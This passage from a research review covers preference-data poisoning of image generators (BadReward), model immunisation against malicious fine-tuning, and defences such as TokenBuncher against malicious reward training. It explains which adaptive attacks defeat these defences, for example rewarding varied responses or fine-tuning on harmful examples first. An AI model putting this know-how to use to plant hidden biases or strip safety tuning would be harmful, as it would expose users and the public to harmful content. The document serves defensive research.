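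Poisoning preference data isn't always the most effective attack. Duan and colleagues compared BadReward with two attacks on ordinary fine-tuning data. They made twelve comparisons using the better result from each side, and BadReward did better in seven, tied in one and did worse in four. The attacks on ordinary fine-tuning data also took effect sooner, because their training pictures showed the unwanted content directly.

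### Ordinary prompts

On 1,920 ordinary prompts, the poisoned generators appeared to work normally. Their CLIP scores and PickScores stayed within 0.6% of the clean models', and FID improved by 4.5% for SDXL and 2.1% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Duan and colleagues don't attribute this improvement to the poisoned data. Many images in the clean preference data came from Flux, another image generator, as did the reference images for FID.

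FID rose by 21% for SDXL and 18% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on prompts containing the attacker's words. This is consistent with a change in what the pictures showed. The CLIP score fell by at most 5.5%. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would probably miss the problem. The scores don't show whether the planted content ever appears for ordinary prompts.

### How common the opportunity is

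Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 image models and found that every one with a public technical report since August 2025 used preference-based training. ByteDance's *Seedream 2.0* (March 2025) had already described preference data, reward models and a training stage that uses both. The survey marks Stable Diffusion 3.5 as having no preference training, but its developers had at least tried it on the previous version. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that Diffusion-DPO made images from two Stable Diffusion 3 models more attractive and improved the spelling in them.

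The survey shows that many developers have a training stage that someone could try to poison. Whether an outsider could reach the data depends on who supplies the pictures and who judges them.

### What the attacker would need

BadReward assumes that the attacker can get prepared pictures into a crowdsourced annotation process. Duan and colleagues put the poisoned pairs into the training data themselves, so their experiments don't show that an outsider could get such pairs past a commercial developer's checks. A Pick-a-Pic user, for example, could have voted dishonestly but could not have submitted a prepared pair, because the app generated the pictures.

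The attacker must also know the internal details of the model underlying the reward model or, for Diffusion-DPO, of the target's image encoder. This is plausible when a developer builds on a public model such as CLIP, but much less so when the developer keeps these parts private.

Alibaba's recent practice doesn't fit these assumptions well. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, collected pictures from a pool of leading generators and had people score each one individually, from 1 to 5. They also tried training a reward model on pairs, but the one trained on individual scores led to better pictures. Their final system uses different reward models for prompt matching, aesthetics and portraits, each adapted from a Qwen vision-language model. A dishonest annotator could still give false scores, but BadReward's results for poisoned pairs don't show how much damage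 that would do.

Using several rewards should also dilute a bias in one of them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) tunes the current generators FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4 with a preference reward and others, including one for faithfulness to the prompt. If three rewards counted equally and only one was poisoned, the bonus of 0.5 for blood would shrink to 0.17. Under the ideal formula, the share of accident pictures with blood would reach 11% instead of 39%. The dilution would be weaker if the other rewards also favoured the planted content.

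An attacker might avoid the annotation process by publishing a poisoned reward model for others to download. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) raises this possibility for language models and shows that a single meaningless token can reverse a poisoned model's preferences. Image developers already reuse public reward models. For example, the FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4 project used PickScore in the training version it released for others to reproduce. The attacker would have to either persuade developers to adopt a new model or tamper with one they already trust.

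Estimates of how much poisoned data an attacker needs also differ. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted harmful behaviour in language models, while *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that an attacker may have to add many poisoned pairs. The amount probably depends on the attacker's goal, since changing a model's response to one unusual phrase should take far less data than changing its general behaviour.

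### Filters and data audits

Duan and colleagues first tried filtering the finished pictures. Of 256 accident pictures from the poisoned generators, 159 showed blood. Stable Diffusion's safety checker blocked only eight of these. Q16, a classifier of inappropriate images, blocked 149, so the share of generated pictures that showed blood and passed the filter fell from 62% to 4%. But Q16 also blocked 43 of the 97 pictures without blood (44%). For the other five goals, neither filter lowered the corresponding share by more than 2.7 percentage points. The filters aren't designed to block eyeglasses or strawberries, so we can infer little from those failures about how they would handle explicit pictures.

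Auditing the preference data was less effective. Duan and colleagues tried six statistical detectors, which looked for unusual pictures, unusual differences within a pair, or unexpectedly low scores from a clean reward model. When they set each detector to flag 1% of clean pairs by mistake, the best one found 6.4% of the poisoned pairs. When they raised that rate to 5%, it found 23.8%.

In the example of 10,000 pairs with 200 poisoned ones, the second setting would remove about 48 poisoned pairs and 490 clean ones, leaving the data still about 1.6% poisoned. In the 2025 experiments, 1% poison sometimes worked as well as 2% or 3%, so this reduction might not stop the attack. Even the best detector's result may overstate how well it finds poisoned pictures. The poisoned pictures in this test came from one generator and the clean ones from 18, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise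 the generator.

Asking new people to judge the pairs wouldn't help much either, since the reviewers in the blind study usually agreed with the attacker's intended choice.

Duan and colleagues discussed training methods that tolerate bad preference data but did not test them. Most of these methods are designed for random mistakes, whereas an attacker's pairs all push the model in the same direction. *DeDPO* (2026), for example, makes preference training for image generators more robust to errors in labels supplied by AI models, which are a different problem from deliberate poisoning. Concept erasure could remove planted content after release, but the developer would first have to know what the attacker planted.

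A developer can also avoid preference data where a simpler reward is enough. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models trained with rule-based scores. The object detector used with Flow-GRPO is a similar kind of reward. It has no preference pairs to poison, but it can't measure whether the picture looks good.

### Clean preference training after earlier poison

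Duan and colleagues challenge the assumption that preference training is a final defence against data poisoned earlier in training. The assumption has some support when the preference data are clean. After Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the examples that taught language models to refuse harmful requests, the models complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a chosen phrase. Training on clean preference data reduced that rate to nearly zero.

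When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned only the reward model's data, even 5% poison had almost no effect. When they combined this with the earlier poison, the harmful behaviour returned in the larger models, though not in the smallest. They conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the planted behaviour without removing it. Running clean DPO between the two poisoned stages largely prevented the later poison from reviving the behaviour.

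Clean training doesn't always suppress planted behaviour so well. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on 10,000 clean examples weakened an attack on a language model but left its success rate above 50%, and made the model worse at reasoning. In image generators, *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning weakened planted behaviour without immediately erasing it, and that training a LoRA adapter weakened it less than updating all the weights.

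BadReward plants its bias during preference training, which often comes late in development. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) places preference training after continued training and supervised fine-tuning, with only prompt engineering left. A developer who follows that order would need another round of training on trusted data to get even the partial protection seen in these experiments.

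## Immunising open models against malicious fine-tuning

A developer can add another round of trusted training only while the model is still private. Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can train the model further, and even fine-tuning on harmless pictures can bring back content that safety tuning had suppressed. Immunisation means changing a model before release so that later malicious fine-tuning fails or takes more effort. The model should still draw ordinary subjects well and learn new ones, because people often download open-weight models to adapt them.

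Earlier protections altered pictures instead of models. Glaze, for example, lets artists make nearly invisible changes to their work that disrupt a generator trained on it. Artists have to do this themselves, and a generator can still be trained on explicit pictures that nobody has altered. With immunisation, the developer who releases the model does the work instead.

### Training against a simulated attacker

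Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, immunise a generator by repeatedly attacking it themselves. In each round, the program fine-tunes the model on pictures of an unwanted subject, as an attacker would. It then adjusts the model's own weights so that this fine-tuning works less well. The objective has two levels:

maximise over θ: L(x₁, c; θ, φ*)

where φ* minimises over φ: L(x₂, c; θ, φ)

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will release, and φ for the weights the attacker trains, such as a LoRA adapter. The subject's name is c, and x₁ and x₂ are two separate samples of pictures of the subject. L is the usual training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the noise in a picture. In the lower level, the attacker chooses φ to make this error as small as possible. In the upper level, the developer chooses θ so that the error stays large even after the attacker has finished.

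Suppose two versions of a model both start with an error of 0.30 on the unwanted subject. After the simulated attack, the first has an error of 0.05 and the second 0.25. A user who only typed prompts might notice no difference between them before the attack, but the second is much better immunised.

Zheng and Yeh want the model to remain adaptable for other subjects, but nothing in this formula rewards that. They change only the cross-attention layers. Running a complete attack in every round would take too much computing, so their simulated attacker makes a single small update each round and continues from there in the next. IMMA's protection therefore depends on how well this simplified attack predicts a real one.

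The IMMA paper tested the method on artists' styles, kinds of object and explicit content, using three common fine-tuning methods. The relearning tests used models from which ESD had already erased the subjects, because ordinary LoRA training brought erased subjects back within a few passes through the pictures. The paper reports that IMMA made the subjects harder to relearn. A later comparison in the GIFT paper found that IMMA also blocked explicit content, but with a serious drawback.

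### Separating harmful pictures from clean ones

*Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents a method that does not simulate an attacker. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new task gets much worse at an old one. Developers usually try to prevent this, but the method is designed to cause it by making harmful pictures so unfamiliar to the model that drawing them becomes a new task.

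Part of their training loss is contrastive, which means that it pulls similar things together and pushes different things apart. For each harmful prompt, it is

‖f − h‖² − λ × max(0, ‖f − s‖² − m)

where f is the compressed picture the model predicts for the prompt, h the average of such predictions for harmful data and s the average for clean data. The weight λ sets how much the separation matters, and m is a distance below which it doesn't count. If each picture were a single number, with f = 2, h = 3, s = 0, λ = 1 and m = 0, the loss would be 1 − 4 = −3. Moving f to 3 would lower it to −9, so training drives the harmful predictions away from the clean ones.

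The method has two versions. Latent transformation changes the compressed picture that the model should predict for a harmful prompt. Noise guidance adds noise with a shifted average to harmful pictures during training. Both also keep training the model on clean pictures so that it doesn't forget those too.

Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected models on harmful pictures. The table shows the share of images that either of two detectors flagged, before and after this attack:

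| Model | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 36%, 42% | 43%, 45% |
| With latent transformation | 24%, 25% | 30%, 31% |
| With noise guidance | 23%, 24% | 35%, 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD | 25%, 34% | 23%, 33% |
| ESD and latent transformation | 26%, 19% | 25%, 19% |
| ESD and noise guidance | 22%, 20% | 26%, 21% |

The ESD rows are more useful than the Stable Diffusion 2.1 rows because the attack had more effect on ESD, and both versions of the method stopped it. The attack lasted only 20 training steps and did little even to the unprotected Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the protected versions of that model were barely tested. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so chance could explain the rise from 25% to 34%, but it is less likely to explain the difference between 34% and 19% after the attack.

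Three human judges found far fewer harmful pictures than the detectors did. On sexual prompts, they put the rate of harmful pictures from unprotected Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 10%, compared with 36% using the detectors. They still preferred the protected versions, which had rates of 1% and 4% before the attack and almost zero after it.

In longer attacks of up to 100 steps, the score from an explicit-image detector never rose above the unprotected model's. The score fell suddenly at around 80 steps. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign of catastrophic forgetting, but picture quality also declined, so the drop may simply reflect worse pictures.

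The protection also reduced image quality somewhat before any attack. FID was 14.4 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 17.7 with ESD and 19.3 with noise guidance. A much more heavily trained version produced harmful pictures 0.7% of the time, and no more than 4% of the time through 200 steps of attack, but its FID was 30.2.

### Protecting ordinary use as well

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, address the missing term in IMMA's formula. Their method also has two levels, but the lower level now represents ordinary use:

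minimise over ψ: I(ψ), starting from θ*

where θ* minimises over θ: P(θ)

P is the ordinary training loss on safe pictures, and θ is all the weights of the denoiser. I is the immunisation loss on harmful pictures, and ψ is the part of θ in the cross-attention layers. In practice the program alternates between the two losses, improving the model on safe pictures and then immunising it. Abdalla and colleagues show that this differs slightly from adding the losses. Because the second update starts where the first ended, the result includes a small correction that depends on the curvature of I. They credit this correction with keeping the immunisation from undoing the improvement on safe pictures.

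The immunisation loss has two parts:

I = −(denoising error on harmful pictures) + β × (distance between the layers' activity and random noise)

The first part of the immunisation makes the model bad at predicting harmful pictures. This may not last on its own, because a network can give useless output while its inner layers still carry the information needed to draw the subject. An attacker would then only have to retrain the last stages. The second part replaces that inner activity with random noise of the same average and spread, an idea that Abdalla and colleagues took from work on language models.

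Abdalla and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.5 by fine-tuning it on explicit pictures, and compared several defences at up to 2,500 training steps. The model with ESD soon produced explicit content again. IMMA prevented this but badly damaged the model's ability to learn anything else. Adding IMMA to ESD neither prevented explicit content nor preserved the ability to learn other things, although protecting erased models was one of IMMA's main purposes. With GIFT, explicit prompts produced noise or failed pictures, and the model could still learn a harmless subject. However, the paper shows this only in sample pictures and reports no harmful-output rates, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

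Further training on a harmless scene improved GIFT's ordinary pictures and also seemed to strengthen its resistance to explicit ones. Harmless training had the opposite effect on ESD in the KAIST experiments, and Abdalla and colleagues leave the reason for later work.

GIFT is gentler than IMMA, and it let some of the protected content through. In a test with van Gogh's style, the model with ESD had relearned the style by step 100, while GIFT prevented relearning completely until about step 600. After that, the GIFT model began to reproduce its training pictures and ignore the prompt. It still couldn't paint new subjects in the style, and this inability is what protects an artist from imitation. The protection may be weaker for explicit content, because close copies of explicit pictures are still explicit.

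Other work has tried to immunise models against more subjects or for longer. Zheng and Yeh followed IMMA with MIMA, which immunises a model against several subjects at once. CLAMP, from 2026, tries to make fine-tuning towards a harmful goal contractive, meaning that each step shrinks differences, so repeated steps settle near one place instead of carrying the model further away. Its developers designed it to hold for thousands of training steps, and it also works on image classifiers and language models.

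### Memorising a substitute

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, propose DiMUM, which makes the model memorise something else in place of the unwanted subject. To remove van Gogh's style, for instance, they train the model on abstract pictures captioned as van Goghs. The loss is

L = R + β × U

where R is the ordinary denoising error on pictures the model should keep, with their own captions, and U is the same error on such pictures when their captions name the removed subject.

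Both terms are ordinary training losses, so training can settle at a point where both are low. Yuan and colleagues argue that older erasure methods never settle, because one term pushes the weights away from the original model while another pulls them back, and training stops somewhere in between. Later training on any similar pictures can then return the weights to where they began. After DiMUM, the loss on the harmless pictures should already be low, so further training on them should change the weights little.

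To test this, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on pictures that didn't contain the removed subject. They then checked for van Gogh's style with a classifier, counting a picture if the style was among the classifier's top three predictions. At worst, the classifier found the style in 2% of pictures after a moderate amount of DiMUM training, compared with 39% for SalUn and 98% for ESD. DiMUM and SalUn had the same FID, about 41, and ESD had 67. More DiMUM training lowered the 2% to 1% but raised FID to 48.

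Yuan and colleagues took a small generator trained on ten kinds of object and removed five of them, one at a time. An attacker with all the remaining training pictures could bring the removed object back in 3% to 25% of pictures when it had been removed with DiMUM, and in 19% to 81% when it had been removed with SalUn.

These are good results against harmless fine-tuning, but someone who wants explicit pictures would presumably train on explicit pictures, or reward them. DiMUM also replaces what the model draws for particular captions, so, like earlier erasure methods, it might leave the model able to draw the subject if something other than the subject's name leads the model to it. Yuan and colleagues did not test either possibility or try to remove explicit content.

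### The Virginia Tech evaluation

Zheng and Yeh, Pan and colleagues, and Abdalla and colleagues each tested their own method against attacks they had chosen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the real attacker behaves differently from the simulated one in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. They tested IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and CondNum (a method for image classifiers), varying the attacker's data, training procedure or starting weights. Their team at Virginia Tech includes Chris Thomas, one of CLAMP's developers.

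They measured protection with the similarity gap ratio, which Zheng and Yeh had introduced:

(S₀ − S₁) / S₀

For an artist's style, S₀ measures how closely the pictures resemble the style after an attack on the unprotected model, and S₁ measures the same after an attack on the immunised one. In one test with van Gogh's style, S₀ was 0.49 and S₁ was 0.35, for a ratio of 28%. A ratio of zero means immunisation made no difference, and a negative ratio means it helped the attacker. For CondNum, the ratio uses classification accuracy instead of similarity.

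The table gives the average protection against the expected attack and after each kind of change. Where the researchers tried several versions of a change, it shows the one that did the most damage on average:

| Method | Expected attack | Changed data | Changed training procedure | Changed starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20% | 6% | 3% | 8% |
| MIMA | 21% | 8% | −5% | Not tested |
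| CLAMP | 30% | 16% | 9% | 10% |
| CondNum | 17% | 6% | 7% | Not tested |

The same changes to the attacks affected the unprotected models' results much less than the immunised models', so the protection fell mainly because the attacker did better against the immunised models. With a changed training procedure, the attacker got closer to every artist's style by starting from the MIMA-immunised model than from the unprotected one.

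The starting values were already modest, and they depend heavily on the similarity measure. The 28% for van Gogh came from DINO, an image-recognition model. On the same pictures, a CLIP-based measure gave 4% and a third measure gave 21%. The average, about 18%, doesn't show whether a person would still recognise van Gogh.

Li and colleagues tried to fix the problem by simulating two of the changes in advance. Against one, the improved defence kept less than half of its original protection in nine out of ten cases. Against the other, IMMA lost protection for all five artists. This suggests that adding a few more simulated attackers isn't enough, although a defence trained on a much wider range of them might do better.

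CLAMP kept most of its protection for one artist when only the data changed, so "cannot reliably protect" is a fairer description than "never protects". Li and colleagues also tested CLAMP on three small language models. Under the expected attack, the protected models gave harmful replies to at most 5% of test requests, but changing the attacker's data raised this to between 60% and 82%. Unprotected models also became more harmful under the changed attack, and CLAMP's advantage over them largely disappeared.

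All the image-generation tests used artists' styles, so any conclusion about explicit or violent pictures is an inference. That inference seems reasonable for IMMA, which simulates the same kind of attacker whatever the subject. Explicit content is also much broader than one painter's style, so a small set of sample pictures represents it less well. But the percentages in the table are not estimates for explicit content. The evaluation did not include GIFT, DiMUM or the contrastive method. The last two do not simulate an attacker, so a defender using them cannot simulate the wrong one.

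### Attacks that use a reward

The tests of IMMA, GIFT, DiMUM and the contrastive method, and the Virginia Tech evaluation, all had the attacker train on example pictures or captions rather than on a reward. It is unclear whether anyone has attacked an immunised image generator with reward fine-tuning, and the result of such an attack is hard to predict.

A well-immunised model could resist fine-tuning with a reward better than fine-tuning on example pictures, because a reward can only reinforce pictures that the model generates during training. If the model makes a harmful picture once in 10,000 tries, only about one in every 2,500 groups of four pictures will contain one. GIFT's noisy output would be hard to improve with a reward for the same reason.

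Other immunised models still produce enough harmful pictures for a reward to amplify. With noise guidance, 24% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures on sexual prompts were harmful after the attack. Under the ideal amplification formula with β = 0.2, a perfectly accurate reward would raise this to 98%. It would raise even the heavily trained version's rate from 0.7% to 51%. A steady rate after 20 steps of training on pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a reward.

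Reward attacks also update the model differently. IMMA makes it hard for an attacker to lower the denoising error on pictures of a subject, whereas a reward attack trains the model to raise a reward score on pictures it generates itself. Since IMMA, MIMA and CLAMP all lost protection when the attacker merely varied ordinary fine-tuning, switching to rewards could plausibly weaken them too. A few newer defences target reward attacks directly.

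### Raising the cost without preventing the attack

Immunisation may still be useful even if it doesn't give complete protection. Zheng and Yeh aimed to make malicious fine-tuning more difficult, and Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT doesn't guarantee full immunity. If immunisation turned an afternoon's work into a month's, many people who might misuse a model would probably give up. Fine-tuning an immunised model could also require skills that most of them lack.

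There is very little evidence about how much time or money attackers need to overcome these defences. Neither the tests of GIFT nor the Virginia Tech evaluation reports either figure. The closest measure is in training steps, where GIFT delayed successful fine-tuning on van Gogh's style from step 100 or earlier to about step 600. That is at least a sixfold increase, but Abdalla and colleagues ran each experiment on a single graphics processor, so even the longer attack was probably cheap. The contrastive method's strongest version lasted through 200 steps, but the test does not show when it would fail. Li and colleagues describe the changes they made as low-cost, which suggests that an attacker who knows about them would need little extra time or money.

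To support the claim that immunisation makes malicious fine-tuning harder, researchers would have to report how much computing and expertise an attacker needs to reach a given rate of harmful outputs, with and without immunisation. They would also have to let the attacker choose the easiest method, including fine-tuning with a malicious reward. An average over several attacks would be misleading, since a real attacker needs only one that works.

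Even if immunisation makes malicious fine-tuning much harder, it might protect less than it seems to, because only one person has to defeat it. Someone who does so with a LoRA adapter can share the file, and other people can then use it without any training of their own. Making fine-tuning harder would still reduce the number of people able to make such adapters and give developers and websites more time to respond.

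Attackers can also use an older generator that was never immunised, so breaking a new model's immunisation is worthwhile only if the new model draws much better pictures. Immunisation is therefore most useful when a new open-weight model is much better than everything already available. That is also when users lose the most if immunisation damages picture quality.

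## Defences aimed at malicious rewards

Zheng and Yeh, like most developers of immunisation methods for image generators, assume that the attacker has harmful images to train on. An attacker who trains the model with a reward needs only prompts and a way to score the images it generates. At least two defences target this kind of attack directly, but both protect language models.

### Why protection against examples may not stop a reward

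When an attacker trains on fixed examples, the target stays the same throughout, so a developer can run similar training in advance and see roughly how it will change the weights. With a reward, the model makes new training pictures in every round, and the scores determine which ones are reinforced. Suppose one picture in 50 contains a little of what the attacker wants. The reward makes such pictures more common in the next round, and a few of those may contain more of it than any in the first. Each round's pictures depend on all the earlier rounds, which makes the training harder to simulate. Also, a defence that makes outside pictures hard to learn may not stop the model from making its own harmful pictures more often.

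Experiments on language models support the distinction. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of attack using similar amounts of computing. On one test, training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on harmful examples produced about as many harmful replies as training it with a harmful reward. But the harmful examples also cut the model's accuracy on school maths problems from 89% to 49%, while the reward attack left it at 89%.

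Defences designed for harmful examples can also work less well against malicious rewards. *HarmRLVR*, a 2026 ACL paper by Liu, Li and colleagues, tested two existing defences and proposed none of its own. T-Vaccine, which prepares a model for harmful examples before release, lowered the success rate of an example-based attack by 15 percentage points but lowered that of a reward attack by only 7. For SafeLoRA, which corrects the weights after fine-tuning, the difference was tiny.

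### Responses that all score the same

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) proposes Reward Neutralization, a defence for language models that tries to make all of a model's responses score the same under a harmful reward. It relies on the way group-based training standardises scores, as in the blue-bowl example. If the attacker's scorer gives four refusals 0.1 each, the mean is 0.1, and subtracting it leaves zero for all four. The standard deviation is also zero, but programs usually add a tiny number to it before dividing, so all four standardised scores are zero and the reward does not change the model.

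Cao trains the model with the developer's own reward, which gives the highest scores to short refusals that contain almost no information and lower scores to refusals that give reasons or add details. A long refusal might mention something related to the harmful request, and an attacker's reward could build on that. Cao trains separately for two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, with 60 to 80 requests for each.

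Cao then attacked three protected models and their ordinary versions for 200 steps, using 20 new requests per subject. The table shows how harmful the responses were, on a scale from 0 to 10, as the attack went on:

| Model | Before the attack | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, protected | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
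| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, protected | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B, ordinary | 0.3 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Ministral 8B, protected | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

According to Cao's summary, ordinary models collapse within 50 steps, but Qwen took longer. The protection clearly helped all three models, but it didn't remove every difference in score. The scores of the protected Llama and Qwen models both rose to about 2, and Qwen's was still rising when the test ended.

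The same scorer supplied the attacker's reward and measured the harm, as in Microsoft's experiment. One pair of sample responses, from step 185, suggests that the scores should be read with caution. The ordinary model answered a dangerous request with repetitive near-nonsense, and the protected model answered "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." The protected model's answer is harmless but isn't a refusal, so the attack had apparently damaged that model without making it useful to the attacker.

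Cao claims that the method works against any harmful reward, but the argument requires only a low average score, which doesn't guarantee equal scores. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 1, the average is only 0.1, but the one that scores 1 gets a standardised score of 3, so training strongly reinforces it. A different reward might also distinguish between refusals that Cao's scorer rated equally.

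Cao tested only one design of malicious reward and did not test an attacker who trains on harmful examples first. The paper gives no figures for how well the protected models handle ordinary requests. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its results are best treated as a promising first test.

### Responses that are all the same

TokenBuncher, the defence that Feng and colleagues propose, tries to make the model give nearly the same response to a harmful request every time, because identical responses get identical scores from any reward that depends only on the request and the response. This is a stricter aim than that of Reward Neutralization, which allows different refusals as long as they score equally. The TokenBuncher paper is due to appear at CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026.

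A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability p to each possible next token. Entropy measures how undecided it is:

H = −Σ p log p

If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.056. Feng and colleagues prove that the size of the update that reward training calls for is at most

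C × √H

where C depends on the model and on the largest possible reward. As the entropy approaches zero, so does the update. The square root weakens the effect, since cutting the entropy to a hundredth cuts the limit only to a tenth. The proof also assumes that the model is still close to where the attack began.

Lowering the entropy directly on a list of harmful requests gave little protection. An attack on the 7B Qwen model still raised the share of harmful replies to 41%, against 45% without the defence, because the model's entropy stayed high on some requests that weren't on the list. Feng and colleagues therefore used reward training for the defence too. The model generates responses to harmful requests, and the reward is higher for those with low entropy, so training also covers unusual responses that a fixed list would miss. On ordinary requests, the reward penalises any change from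 the original model.

TokenBuncher also adds noise to the tokens that the model almost never chooses. If the next token of a refusal has a probability of 99%, and most of the remaining 1% belongs to a token that begins a harmful answer, an attacker who weakens the refusal will get the harmful answer. TokenBuncher trains the model to spread that 1% randomly over all the other tokens, so weakening the refusal mostly produces gibberish.

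Feng and colleagues attacked three language models with four reward-training algorithms. They compared TokenBuncher with four defences designed for harmful examples, including CTRAP, which Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CTRAP*, also presented at ACL. CTRAP is meant to make the whole model collapse if someone trains it towards harm. The table averages the share of harmful replies over all the models and algorithms, before and after the attack, on two standard sets of harmful requests:

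| Defence | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14%, 48% | 12%, 78% |
| RepNoise | 6%, 49% | 3%, 75% |
| CTRAP | 1%, 38% | 0.2%, 73% |
| Booster | 0.3%, 40% | 0%, 66% |
| SEAM | 6%, 42% | 3%, 71% |
| TokenBuncher | 0%, 0.5% | 0%, 0.7% |

Before the attack, Booster looked almost as safe as TokenBuncher, so a developer who tested only the released model could not have told which defence would last. TokenBuncher's highest rate of harmful replies after any of these attacks was 1.9%. The paper's text gives an average of 0.28%, but the figures in its table average about 0.6%. This discrepancy is small compared with the gap between TokenBuncher and the other defences. One classifier supplied the reward and a different one counted harmful replies, which makes this evidence stronger than Cao's.

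The protection had little effect on ordinary use. Accuracy on school maths problems changed by less than two percentage points, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the models answered fell by 2 to 3 points. The protection also still worked after three kinds of harmless fine-tuning, with a reward attack producing harmful replies at most 0.64% of the time.

### When the attacker changes the attack

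Feng and colleagues also tested attackers who know how TokenBuncher works. One of them rewarded varied responses as well as harmful ones, to bring back the differences that the defence had removed. The table shows the share of harmful replies from the 7B Qwen model on HarmBench and StrongREJECT:

| Version of TokenBuncher | Original reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 1.3%, 2.2% | 45%, 72% |
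| With noise | 0.8%, 0.3% | 0.2%, 1.6% |

Without the noise, the changed reward did almost as much damage as an attack on an unprotected model. Making the responses alike therefore protected the model only against an attacker who didn't adapt. Adding the noise left the attacker with little harmful content and reduced the model's maths accuracy from 88% to 58%.

Longer training and more random sampling also failed to overcome the defence, with rates of at most 3.1%. The attacker did better by training on requests very different from the developer's, which raised the rate to about 14%. A little extra defensive training on similar requests brought it back to 0.5% or less, but a developer can't give that training to copies that people have already downloaded. The immunised image generators in the Virginia Tech evaluation had the same weakness.

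An attacker can get around the defence in a more basic way by training the model on harmful examples before using the reward. The examples can teach the model a harmful response that it would never have produced on its own, which the reward can then reinforce. In a test of this attack, the attacker could recover some harmful behaviour, but the model lost general ability. Feng and colleagues made that loss more severe by combining TokenBuncher with SEAM, which makes training on harmful examples damage the model. They acknowledge that current defences against harmful examples are imperfect and that TokenBuncher isn't a complete solution.

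### What an image version would need

None of these percentages can be applied to image generators, because the same method can have different effects in image and text models. Microsoft's harmful reward, for example, transferred much more weakly to other kinds of harm in images than in text. A brief search found no defence for image generators designed specifically against malicious rewards, although *RL for Consistency Models* warned in 2024 that a malicious reward function makes this kind of fine-tuning easy to misuse.

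An image version would first need a substitute for written refusals, because an image generator normally draws something for every prompt. The closest substitute would be one fixed picture, such as a plain grey square, for every harmful prompt. AlignGuard tested a black picture as the preferred answer in safety tuning, and it worked less well than a safe version of the scene. The test wasn't meant to stop a reward attack, but it suggests that teaching a generator to refuse in this way can have drawbacks.

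The pictures would also have to be almost exactly alike, because image scores vary continuously and standardising them can turn a trivial difference into a strong signal. If three nearly grey squares score 0.100 and the fourth scores 0.101, their standardised scores are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, the same as if the fourth had scored 1. Random differences should cancel out over many rounds, but if the score rises slightly whenever a faint human outline appears, training could gradually strengthen the outline.

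TokenBuncher's proof doesn't apply to diffusion models, because it assumes that the model chooses from a list of tokens. In the usual reward training for diffusion models, the network predicts the mean of each random step, and the sampling program sets how widely the result can vary around it. Anyone who has the weights controls that program, so the developer can't remove the randomness and would have to train the network to cancel its effect.

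Cancelling it is possible in principle. In a flow model, the network could predict

velocity = (current value − target value) / share of noise

whenever it recognises a harmful prompt. Suppose the target for a pixel is 0.5 and half the noise remains. If the pixel is now at 0.2, the velocity is −0.6, and moving back over the remaining half of the path gives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A pixel at 0.9 has a velocity of 0.8 and also ends at 0.5. Every starting noise would therefore lead to the same picture. But guided sampling combines this prediction with one made without the prompt, which still varies, so some differences could return.

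The bigger problem is that ordinary prompts can also produce harmful pictures. TokenBuncher can make responses to harmful requests nearly identical while leaving responses to ordinary requests varied. In the PickScore audit, ordinary requests for a photo of a woman produced pictures varied enough for a reward to favour the sexualised ones. A developer can't make all pictures of women identical without ruining the generator, so a defence based on equal scores would leave these prompts open to a malicious reward. This defence would probably work better for subjects that rarely appear unless someone asks for them.

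GIFT, the immunisation method by Abdalla and colleagues, may be the nearest equivalent to TokenBuncher's noise, because it scrambles the network's internal activity for harmful content, but its tests trained the model on example pictures rather than with a reward. A convincing test of any image version of TokenBuncher would use several rewards, include ordinary prompts, and let the attacker train on example pictures first. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because a few harmful pictures could restore the variety that the defence depends on removing. A defence against malicious rewards for image generators would therefore also need immunisation against training on example pictures, which is still unreliable.

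## Removing explicit images from the training data

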